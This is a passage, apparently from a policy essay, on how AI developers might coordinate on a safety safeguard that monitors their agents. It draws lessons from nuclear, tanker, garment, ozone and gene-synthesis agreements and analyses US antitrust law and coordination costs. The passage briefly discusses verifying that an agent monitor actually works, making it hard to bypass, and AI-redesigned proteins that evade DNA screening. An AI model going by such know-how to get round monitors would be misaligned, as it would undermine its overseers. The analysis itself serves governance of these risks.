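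In 2002 the association announced a redesign that would require outside certification of headquarters and plants, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The requirement took effect in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

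These results are a reason to doubt that an auditor can make a weak promise work. The certifiers checked whether a company's management system met the program's standard, and a plant could presumably meet that standard without reducing its emissions. For A's safeguard, the equivalent mistake would be to certify that A has a monitoring policy without testing whether the monitor catches anything.

King was more hopeful about the redesign. In an essay for Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited evidence that members had become more likely to run environmental systems that reduce toxic waste. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires audits, which nearly 1,200 facilities undergo. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since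 2017. Without a comparison with other plants, we can't tell how much membership contributed to that fall.

Responsible Care may have done more to protect the chemical industry's reputation than to reduce its air pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. The reduced harm was good for the companies, but it also gave each of them less reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness.

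### Nuclear operators and their shared exposure

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Around 2010 these companies were 26 utilities with 104 reactors.

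INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. If a large reactor sold about $400 million of electricity a year (a round figure for illustration), the dues came to roughly a quarter of 1 percent of sales. The repairs and training that inspectors asked for cost more, but they also kept plants running, so part of that spending paid for itself.

Around the same time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years for a two-week inspection. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other plants. INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades only to the utilities' chief executives, in a private room at an annual conference. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

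Stronger penalties backed up this peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally strict oversight, and it risked losing its coverage. No utility left. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates, grades and industry pressure among the reasons it works.

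INPO could also turn to the government. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO kept pressing the company, and eventually the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

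Utilities accepted this scrutiny largely because an accident at any plant could hurt them all. The blogger Jack Devanney gives a financial reason: American plants in effect insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. Public opinion is a second shared risk. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026), an INPO executive says that a significant event at any plant creates problems for the entire industry.

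Safety improved after INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and Place said that the industry has beaten its target for reducing serious events every year since 2020. However, we can't tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members, and federal regulation also became stricter after the accident.

Nuclear operators also had unusually little reason to cheat. King and Lenox pointed out that regulation limited competition among utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety lost few customers. This corresponds to an m close to zero in the contest formula. It would explain why inspections every two years were frequent enough, whereas at m = 5 rivals must discover a breach within about 12 months.

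New reactor companies compete for investors and customers, so their dealings with INPO are a test of whether the system works among rivals. Place said they want to protect their designs, and INPO is preparing confidentiality agreements so it can talk to some of them. It has had little contact with others, many of which make very small reactors. AI developers are more like these new companies than the old utilities.

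### Oil tankers and rules that inspectors can check

After a tanker unloads, some oil stays stuck to its tanks. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this residue at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Crews used to wash it out with seawater and pump the mixture overboard. This released a million tons or more of oil a year, about twice as much as accidents did.

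An international convention known as MARPOL addressed the problem with two kinds of rule. The first limited discharges. Near coasts, a ship could release only water that left no visible oil, and farther out it could release no more than 60 liters of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage without cargo, it could release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For the average tanker, that is about 7 tons instead of 400.

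The second kind of rule required equipment. New tankers had to have separate tanks for ballast, the water that keeps an empty ship stable, so that the ballast never touched the oil. They also needed a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older tankers could choose one or the other.

If cost decided compliance, tanker owners would have obeyed the discharge limits and resisted the equipment rule. The separate ballast tanks required by the equipment rule added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could save about $17,000 of oil per voyage. Owners may have passed up this saving partly because the oil often belonged to an oil company, while the crew of an independent tanker did the extra work.

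In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found far higher compliance with the equipment rule, even though it was the more expensive of the two and owners had strong economic reasons to break both. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten tankers had the equipment required of them. The two rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributed the difference to how the rules were designed.

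To catch an illegal discharge, a plane or patrol boat usually had to find the ship and its oil at sea, and the evidence could disappear within days. In many cases only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and it often had little interest in doing so. A missing ballast tank was visible in every port, and the port's government could detain the ship. If a quarter of port visits included an inspection (an invented figure), a tanker without the equipment would have a 94 percent chance of getting caught within ten visits.

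The equipment rule also prevented most violations, because an owner would have needed a shipyard willing to build an illegal tanker. Developers could imitate this by building A's monitor into the software that starts every agent, so that no agent could run without the monitor. This would protect less well than a steel tank, because A's engineers can rewrite software in an afternoon.

Shipping countries accepted the equipment rule mainly because the United States was proposing something more expensive, a second hull for every tanker. A credible threat of stricter regulation can therefore help competitors agree on a moderate rule. MARPOL also had a minimum participation clause, which allowed it to take effect only after 15 countries with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

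### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh accord

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands had long known that many Bangladeshi factories were unsafe. But a brand that paid for repairs would have had higher costs than rivals that didn't, and those rivals often used the same factories.

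The Worker Rights Consortium, a group that monitors factories, estimated that making Bangladesh's garment industry safe would cost $3 billion over five years. The country exported about 7 billion garments a year, so the cost was roughly 9 cents per garment. Its clothing exports were worth a little over $20 billion a year, so the cost was slightly less than 3 percent of their value. This is close to what would count as a modest safety cost for an AI developer.

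In 2012, before the disaster, PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a safety agreement that would take effect only when four companies had joined. The only other company to sign was the German retailer Tchibo. The condition protected PVH from paying alone, as an assurance contract should, but it did not lead enough other brands to join.

After the Rana Plaza collapse, public pressure led dozens of brands to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh within weeks, and the number eventually passed 200. The accord covered about 1,600 factories with some 2 million workers. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it, so the factory could not switch to another brand in the accord.

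The brands could be penalized too, because unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result. Unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. Each brand contributed at most $500,000 a year to running the accord, so that settlement equaled more than four years of maximum contributions.

By 2018 the factories had completed about 85 percent of the repairs that engineers had ordered in the first inspections, and the share later rose above 90 percent. Many repairs were late, but the brands had achieved far less with their own private audits, which had missed or tolerated serious structural dangers.

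The effect of the arbitration clause is less clear. A rival group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, did not give unions that power, yet it also reported that its factories had completed more than 90 percent of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both groups used outside inspections and required all members to drop any factory that would not cooperate. These shared features may explain most of the success, although the threat of arbitration probably helped keep brands in the accord committed.

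### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Each country gained by using cheap CFCs, while all countries shared the damage.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated that the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs. The minimum coalition for the United States was therefore one, as in the running example at m = 1 before counting the running cost.

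Cheap substitutes also weakened industry's opposition to a rule against CFCs. Large producers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, which smaller competitors could not easily make, so the rule would move customers to products DuPont and its large rivals sold. AI developers would be in a similar position if they could sell a safeguard, but A earns nothing from monitoring its own agents.

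Two clauses dealt with countries that might not join. The protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, which assured early members that most large users would bear the cost too. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying some products containing CFCs from them.

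The trade limits reversed the usual incentive to stay out, because a country outside the protocol lost more suppliers and customers with every new member, whereas A gains more by skipping its safeguard as more of its rivals adopt theirs. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled substances.

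Detection was the Montreal Protocol's weak point. Countries report their own production and consumption, and the protocol usually responds to violations with advice and money before threatening penalties. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. The agreement survived this delay of more than five years in detection because one illegal producer could not gain a lasting advantage over the rest of the world.

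### Gene synthesis companies

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to build a dangerous virus. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and an employee then checks suspicious orders and the customers who placed them. The companies compete on price and speed, and delaying a legitimate order makes a company less competitive on both.

Providers seldom publish the cost of screening an order, but two nonprofits, IBBIS and SecureDNA, offer free screening software, so most of the cost is staff time. If one order in 100 needs an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour (invented figures), screening adds $1 to the average order. As DNA gets cheaper and expert time doesn't, this cost becomes a larger share of the price.

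Several leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That would be good coverage for a pact that could tolerate some outsiders, but a customer with bad intentions needs only one company that doesn't screen. The consortium's main penalty is loss of membership, and a customer may not care whether a supplier belongs.

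Tests have found serious gaps in DNA screening. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The group had used simple tricks to disguise the fragments, so some of the 36 may have screened their orders and still missed the kind of sequence that screening is meant to catch.

AI has added another way to evade screening. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize the genes for them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. A fixed list of dangerous sequences would have become obsolete even if every company had used it.

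Government rules were still unsettled at the start of 2026. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened their orders. This would have worked like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, since companies that refused to screen would have lost valuable customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they had not issued a replacement by the end of the year. No federal law required all providers to screen. The European Commission proposed such a requirement for the European Union in December 2025, and a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would create one in the United States.

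### Which features went with success

The table separates the two tanker rules because their results were so different.

| Case | Coverage | Penalty | Detection | Conditionality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About a third of plants | Peer pressure; expulsion in theory | Self-grading, then outside certification | None | No clear cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
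| Nuclear operators | All US operators | Costlier insurance, dismissals, shutdown | Peer inspection every two years | None, but an accident hurts all | Large safety gains, cause uncertain |
| Tanker discharge limits | Ships of member countries | Fines, seldom applied | Patrols at sea | 15 countries with half of tonnage | Poor compliance |
| Tanker equipment rule | The same ships | Detention in port | Inspection in any port | The same | Over 90% compliance |
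| Bangladesh accord | Over 200 brands, about 1,600 factories | Loss of orders; arbitration | Independent engineers, public reports | None in 2013; four signatures in 2012 | About 85% of repairs in five years |
| Montreal Protocol | Now every country | Trade limits on outsiders | National reports, air measurements | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | About 99% phased out |
| Gene synthesis | About 80% of capacity | Loss of membership | Mostly the companies themselves | None | Wide gaps in tests |

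In the more successful cases, a company or country that refused to cooperate could lose something it needed, such as insurance, entry to a port, orders or trade. Exclusion is more practical than a fine because nobody has to calculate the right amount or collect it. The chemical and gene synthesis programs could exclude a company only from the program itself.

Successful agreements also tended to require something specific that an outsider could check, such as a fire door or a ballast tank. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception because it relied on countries' own reports, but it also had the cheapest substitutes and the strongest private reasons to comply. Inspectors helped much less when they checked only a company's procedures, as in Responsible Care after 2005.

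A low safety cost was not enough to secure cooperation in other industries. Tanker crews broke a rule even though following it could save oil worth thousands of dollars, and clothing brands declined to spend 9 cents per garment on safety until more than 1,000 people had died. AI developers have also broken promises that would have been easy to keep. A low cost reduces the penalty needed to enforce an agreement, but someone still has to impose that penalty.

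Conditionality mattered less than the running example suggests. It helped bring two treaties into force, since each government wanted to know that others would join. None of the six agreements relied on members threatening to drop their own safeguards if one member cheated. Perhaps this is because that threat is unattractive when the safeguards protect people's lives, while excluding the offender leaves everyone else's protection in place.

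These six cases can't establish a general rule. They are well-known agreements chosen for their contrasts, and a random sample might include many that failed without attracting attention. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, far more than six cases can cover. Strong penalties also often accompanied good detection, which makes their effects hard to separate. Several of the agreements followed disasters, so public anger may explain some of their success. Mitchell's comparison is the most informative because it holds the industry, the countries and the period constant.

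### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than these industries did. At the current rate, the compute used to train frontier models grows about 25-fold in the two years between INPO's inspections. An AI developer that takes five years to install a safeguard may miss the whole period in which it mattered, whereas a factory that takes five years to finish its repairs is only late. Auditors of AI companies would therefore need continuous access, and developers would have to update the test as often as their models change.

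Talks are easier because there are few frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord, compared with more than 200 brands that signed the clothing accord in Bangladesh. But each developer's participation matters more. The clothing accord could repair 1,600 factories while other brands stayed outside, whereas at m = 5 a pact among A, B and C fails if any one of them refuses. Peer inspection would also be harder, because B's engineers would see A's research while checking A's monitor.

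A shipowner who broke the discharge rules saved some trouble on each voyage but could not take over world shipping. Other owners could still report the violation the next year, and a port could punish it. If a small lead in AI lets one developer automate its research and stay ahead permanently, a penalty a year later may have no effect. These older cases are therefore a better guide to a commercial race with an m of 1 to 5 than to a race for a single breakthrough.

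Governments also had less reason to protect violators in the older industries. Some countries expect advanced AI to give them military superiority, which none expected from CFCs or dirty tankers, so a government might shield its leading AI developer from foreign inspectors. The European Union can block AI models from its market, much as a port can detain a ship. That threat can put pressure on developers that want European customers, but a developer with state support and a large home market could manage without them.

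## Adding up what the coordination itself costs

American nuclear utilities pay dues to INPO on top of what they spend on repairs. A pact among A, B and C would have similar overheads. It would also carry a legal risk, because US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors.

If all three developers run the safeguard, their joint payoff rises from 0.80 V to 0.90 V because a disaster becomes less likely. If the prize V is 300 units, that is a gain of 30 units. Running the safeguard costs 3 of those units, so the pact benefits the developers only if arranging and maintaining it costs them less than 27 units.

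### Estimating each cost

Comparing dollar costs with these units requires a conversion rate. For a company of Anthropic's size, a safeguard that takes 5 percent of its compute has a cost of about $2 billion a year. That safeguard costs A 1 unit in the example, so if the race lasts a year, a unit is worth roughly $2 billion. The table assumes three developers of Anthropic's size, with combined revenue of about $133 billion a year. Most of the other inputs are invented to show the method.

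| Cost | How to estimate it | Inputs | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Staff time and lawyers' fees | $10 million per developer | 0.02 |
| Audits | Evaluators' pay and overheads | Six evaluators per developer | 0.01 |
| Leaked secrets | Chance of a leak × what an outsider gains | 10% chance that D gains a month | 0.3 |
| Smaller lead | Rise in an outsider's chance of winning | 13 days off a six-month lead, m = 5 | 0.8 |
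| Legal risk | Chance of losing in court × triple damages | 10% chance; damages of 1% of revenue | 0.2 |
| Slower products | Delay × yearly growth in customers' benefit | 13 days; $100 billion a year | 1.8 |
| Weaker competition | Chance of collusion × overcharge | 10% chance of prices 10% higher | 0.7 |
| Barriers to entry | Chance of deterring a newcomer × the price cut it would bring | 5% chance; 10% price cut | 0.3 |

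The developers bear the first five costs, which total about 1.3 units. Their customers bear the other three, which total about 2.8.

The estimate for audits assumes a salary of $400,000 a year, around what Karpf (2026) often sees Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Six evaluators at that salary, with as much again for overheads, cost $4.8 million a year. Karpf warns that evaluators on a fifth of that pay would end up applying for jobs at the company they were checking. Paying them that little would save each developer about $2 million a year, less than a thousandth of a unit, which is not worth the conflict of interest.

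Leaks among the members mostly cancel out, because A and C lose whatever B gains from learning A's methods. A may still refuse to sign because it fears such leaks. A leak to D, the outsider six months behind, hurts all three members. If D gained a month, its chance of winning at m = 5 would rise by about 1 percentage point, and the members would lose 2.7 units. If D stole the model weights and caught up, the members would lose about 64 units, more than twice what the pact is worth to them. Evaluators who check A's monitor need its records but not the weights, so developers can avoid most of this risk by limiting access.

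The barrier to entry comes mainly from fixed costs. An audit bill of $4.8 million is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would delay a developer with a thousandth of Anthropic's compute budget by more than a month. Exempting small developers, or charging them in proportion to their compute, would remove most of this barrier.

Weaker competition is the hardest cost to estimate. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", whose models overtake each other on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A rule about one safeguard barely affects that competition. But executives who meet regularly to discuss safety could also discuss prices, and each 1 percent increase would cost customers about $1.3 billion a year.

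### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts don't apply those words literally, since almost any contract restrains someone. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendants can then show that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

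A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. This means the companies can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. The Justice Department can prosecute the executives responsible, who face up to ten years in prison.

Felstead explains that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. The case also gives AI developers a little more hope, because the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football. It did so because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, though it still struck the limits down.

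Developers can't count on safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

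A, B and C therefore need to show that their pact helps competition. They can reasonably argue that the safeguard does, because customers can't see how well a developer monitors its agents, and a common audited standard would help them compare products. Each developer would also still set its own prices, release dates and research plans. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to product standards that competitors write together, as long as the process is fair. An agreement to slow research is much harder to defend because its whole purpose is to make products improve more slowly.

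### Why an effective pact is easy to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If A, B and C each decide independently to run the safeguard, they have not made an agreement, even if each was watching the others. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one.

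An effective pact provides those facts. Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for leaving that make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. If A, B and C promised in writing to monitor their agents for as long as the others did, their signatures would prove the agreement, and the auditor's monthly reports would show that each company had carried it out. Vaguer terms would help the developers in court but make cheating easier.

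For a modest safeguard, the developers would do better to admit that they have an agreement and defend its terms. They can keep the terms narrow, with no limits on research and no discussion of prices or release dates.

Excluding offenders as a penalty worked well in other industries, but competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a rival may be organizing an illegal boycott. It is legally safer for an insurer or a government buyer to decide for itself whether to drop a developer that fails an audit.

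### Ranking the mechanisms by legal exposure

Compute thresholds, caps and waiting periods carry the least legal risk if a legislature imposes them. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is clearly not a conspiracy. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. The same cap would be very risky as a private agreement, because the developers would be agreeing to do less research.

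Shared evaluations can create antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists concerns including output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of competitively sensitive information. A monthly report that A's monitor is running raises hardly any of these concerns. The risk is much greater if a failed test triggers a pause for everyone. Separate contracts with a shared auditor help, but Felstead notes that one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

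The antitrust risk of voluntary commitments ranges from almost none to a great deal. A pledge that one company makes independently involves no agreement. Similar pledges by several companies are riskier because plaintiffs can argue that the companies coordinated them. A conditional pledge that rivals have accepted is plainly an agreement, and its legality depends on whether it covers a safeguard or the speed of research.

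Merger, assist and profit-sharing clauses carry the most antitrust risk. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a bar exam course provider agreed to leave the Georgia market to a rival in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the rival's course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face. An assist clause that rewarded a laggard for leaving the race would look similar. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had pooled their profits. A windfall clause that each company signed separately with a charity would be safer.

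A merger of A and B would be legal if it survived review by the competition authorities, but it probably wouldn't. The authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. Three developers with equal shares score 3,333, and a merger of two of them would raise the score to 5,556. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 to a total above 1,800.

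Government approval doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune just because officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The White House Accord therefore probably gives its signatories little protection for anything they agree to at their regular meetings, although it would make a federal prosecution less likely.

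### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

When Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He suggested that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

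These statements became the core of *Buist v. Anthropic*, which four consumers filed in federal court in California on September 18. The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and they hope to represent a class of customers. These details come from *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

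The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They present the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the *Professional Engineers* ruling they may not need to, because sincere concern about safety doesn't excuse an agreement to compete less.

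The case has weaknesses. Executives can endorse a general idea without agreeing on a date, a limit or a way to enforce it, so the endorsements alone are weak evidence of a contract. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies were working on. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. This loss is hard to measure because it requires comparing the models they received with models that nobody built. No ruling had emerged by early December.

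The plaintiffs also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, so their position allows A, B and C to seek a law that requires the safeguard.

The government has been mostly hostile to the idea of an antitrust exemption. On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a lasting barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

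Sources disagree about how much the companies are asking for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The day before the lawsuit, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. The plaintiffs note in their complaint that Congress has enacted no such exemption.

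### Legal routes without a broad exemption

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The table sets out the main options.

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open | Status in late 2026 |
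|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan | Private and state lawsuits | Available now, but replies can be slow |
| New guidelines on collaboration between competitors | General rules that companies can follow | Private and state lawsuits | The agencies opened a public inquiry by June; experts were still asking for guidance in November |
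| Standards body | An open process that courts usually judge by the rule of reason | Lawsuits over unfair standards | Available now |
| Registered research venture | Rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | Limits on the speed of research | Available now under a 1984 law |
| Narrow exemption | Protection from the lawsuits it covers | Anything outside its terms | Senators put one in the defense bill earlier in 2026; not law by September 18 |
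| Law that requires the safeguard | Compliance is not a conspiracy | Anything the companies agree beyond it | No federal law; partial rules in some states and the EU |

Companies have wanted guidance for some time. Anthropic asked for it in 2024, the same year the two agencies withdrew guidelines on collaboration that had been in place since 2000. The agencies set a useful precedent in 2014, when they said that companies could usually share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

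For A's safeguard, the obvious first step is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the draft pact. One of the Chamber's respondents thought such a letter suited the problem well but had little confidence in today's agencies. A favorable letter would not stop customers from suing, but it would probably help the developers persuade a court that the pact was reasonable.

Another respondent preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. The respondent also objected to the argument for relying on existing principles alone, because it could lead agencies and perhaps courts to excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that trade-off, and the respondent feared that accepting it could lead to excusing such harm for many other social and economic goals. The agencies could avoid this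 problem by issuing a letter that says they found no significant harm to competition. They could more easily reach that conclusion about a shared safeguard than about a slowdown.

### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading developers want to write rules that newcomers can't afford and then coordinate under their protection. Ferguson objects to this combination, and said the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure talks about AI safety. One of the Chamber's respondents pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

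Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but finds that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the company already follows the practices it wants the government to require of everyone.

The running example supports him. Suppose A already runs the safeguard at m = 5 and a new law, which A asked for, makes B and C run it too. A's expected payoff rises by about 20 units. B and C gain almost exactly as much from the lower risk of disaster as they lose in competitive position, so paying to run the safeguard leaves each about 1 unit worse off. Nearly all of the private benefit therefore goes to A. But the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 83 to 90 percent, so the law may still be worth having.

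Supporters of a narrow exemption reply that it need not protect anyone's market position. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants a mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. For A's safeguard, the exemption could cover only an agreement to run a named safety measure and publish the audit results. Congress could exclude agreements on prices, customers, release dates and the speed of research. It could also let any developer join on equal terms, and end the exemption after three years unless it voted to renew it.

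Such an exemption would not keep newcomers out, because a developer outside the pact would have no new duties and would gain slightly on the members. Compulsory rules with high fixed costs would be a barrier, but lawmakers can limit them to large developers. Members might still use their meetings to discuss prices. They could reduce that risk by letting the auditor handle most communication and having lawyers present at any meetings.

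The critics make a persuasive case against a broad exemption for a slowdown, because it would be hard to tell whether companies were holding back products for safety or for profit. Their case against an exemption for one safeguard is much weaker. But companies may not need that exemption, because a pact limited to one safeguard has a good chance of surviving the rule of reason. A clear letter from the agencies would probably be enough.

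### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

Under the estimates above, the developers gain 30 units from the pact on A's safeguard. Running the safeguard costs 3 and coordination costs about 1.3, so they end up nearly 26 units ahead. Even if they had to commit all the costs in advance, the pact would be worth trying if it had better than about a one-in-seven chance of working.

The gain from the pact is smaller if some developers would run the safeguard anyway. If A would, the pact adds only 20 units to the joint payoff before subtracting the 2 units B and C spend running their safeguards, so the limit on coordination costs falls from 27 units to 18. The limit also falls if the safeguard is more expensive. If it cost all three developers five times as much to run and prevented the same amount of harm, the limit would fall from 27 units to 15.

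Legal risk could use up much of that. Suppose the developers agreed to a slowdown instead, and customers had a 50 percent chance of proving that it had reduced the value of their subscriptions by 10 percent. Triple that loss, based on a year's revenue, would be about $40 billion in damages, so the expected cost would be 10 units. A court can also make any one developer pay the whole amount, which might deter the richest from signing.

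The developers' calculation leaves out everyone else. Let H be the harm that a disaster would do to the public, and L the loss to customers from slower products and weaker competition. The pact reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so for society as a whole it is worthwhile if

coordination cost + real cost < 0.10 × (V + H) − L.

If the public would lose as much as the whole prize (H = 300 units), the limit rises from 30 units to about 57, after subtracting 2.8 for customers. If H is ten times the prize, the limit is about 327. Both limits are slightly too low because the extra money customers pay when prices rise goes to the developers. The public may therefore want an agreement that the developers would find too expensive, which is a reason for governments to pay for audits or to require the safeguard by law.

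The result depends far more on how well the safeguards work than on the cost of auditors and lawyers. Suppose all three safeguards together reduced the risk by only 1 percentage point. The developers would have no reason to coordinate, because their gain of 3 units would only just cover the running cost. Society would benefit only if a disaster would cost the public more than about 410 units, or $820 billion. Disagreements about the value of a pact are therefore often about the danger, and better estimates of the overheads would not resolve them.

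The next table compares the four mechanisms, starting with the one that carries the least legal exposure. "Pressure removed" refers to the 13 units that A gains at m = 5 by skipping the safeguard while its rivals run theirs. The last column uses the earlier size limits for a modest safety cost, a delay of three to about 30 days.

| Mechanism | Running cost | Legal exposure | Pressure removed | Safety cost it can carry |
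|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds, caps and waiting periods set by law | Low for a threshold; higher for caps and waiting periods, which need detailed compute records | Very low | Little at current fines; all of it if regulators detect most breaches and can close a large market | Modest for a threshold; large for a cap or a long waiting period |
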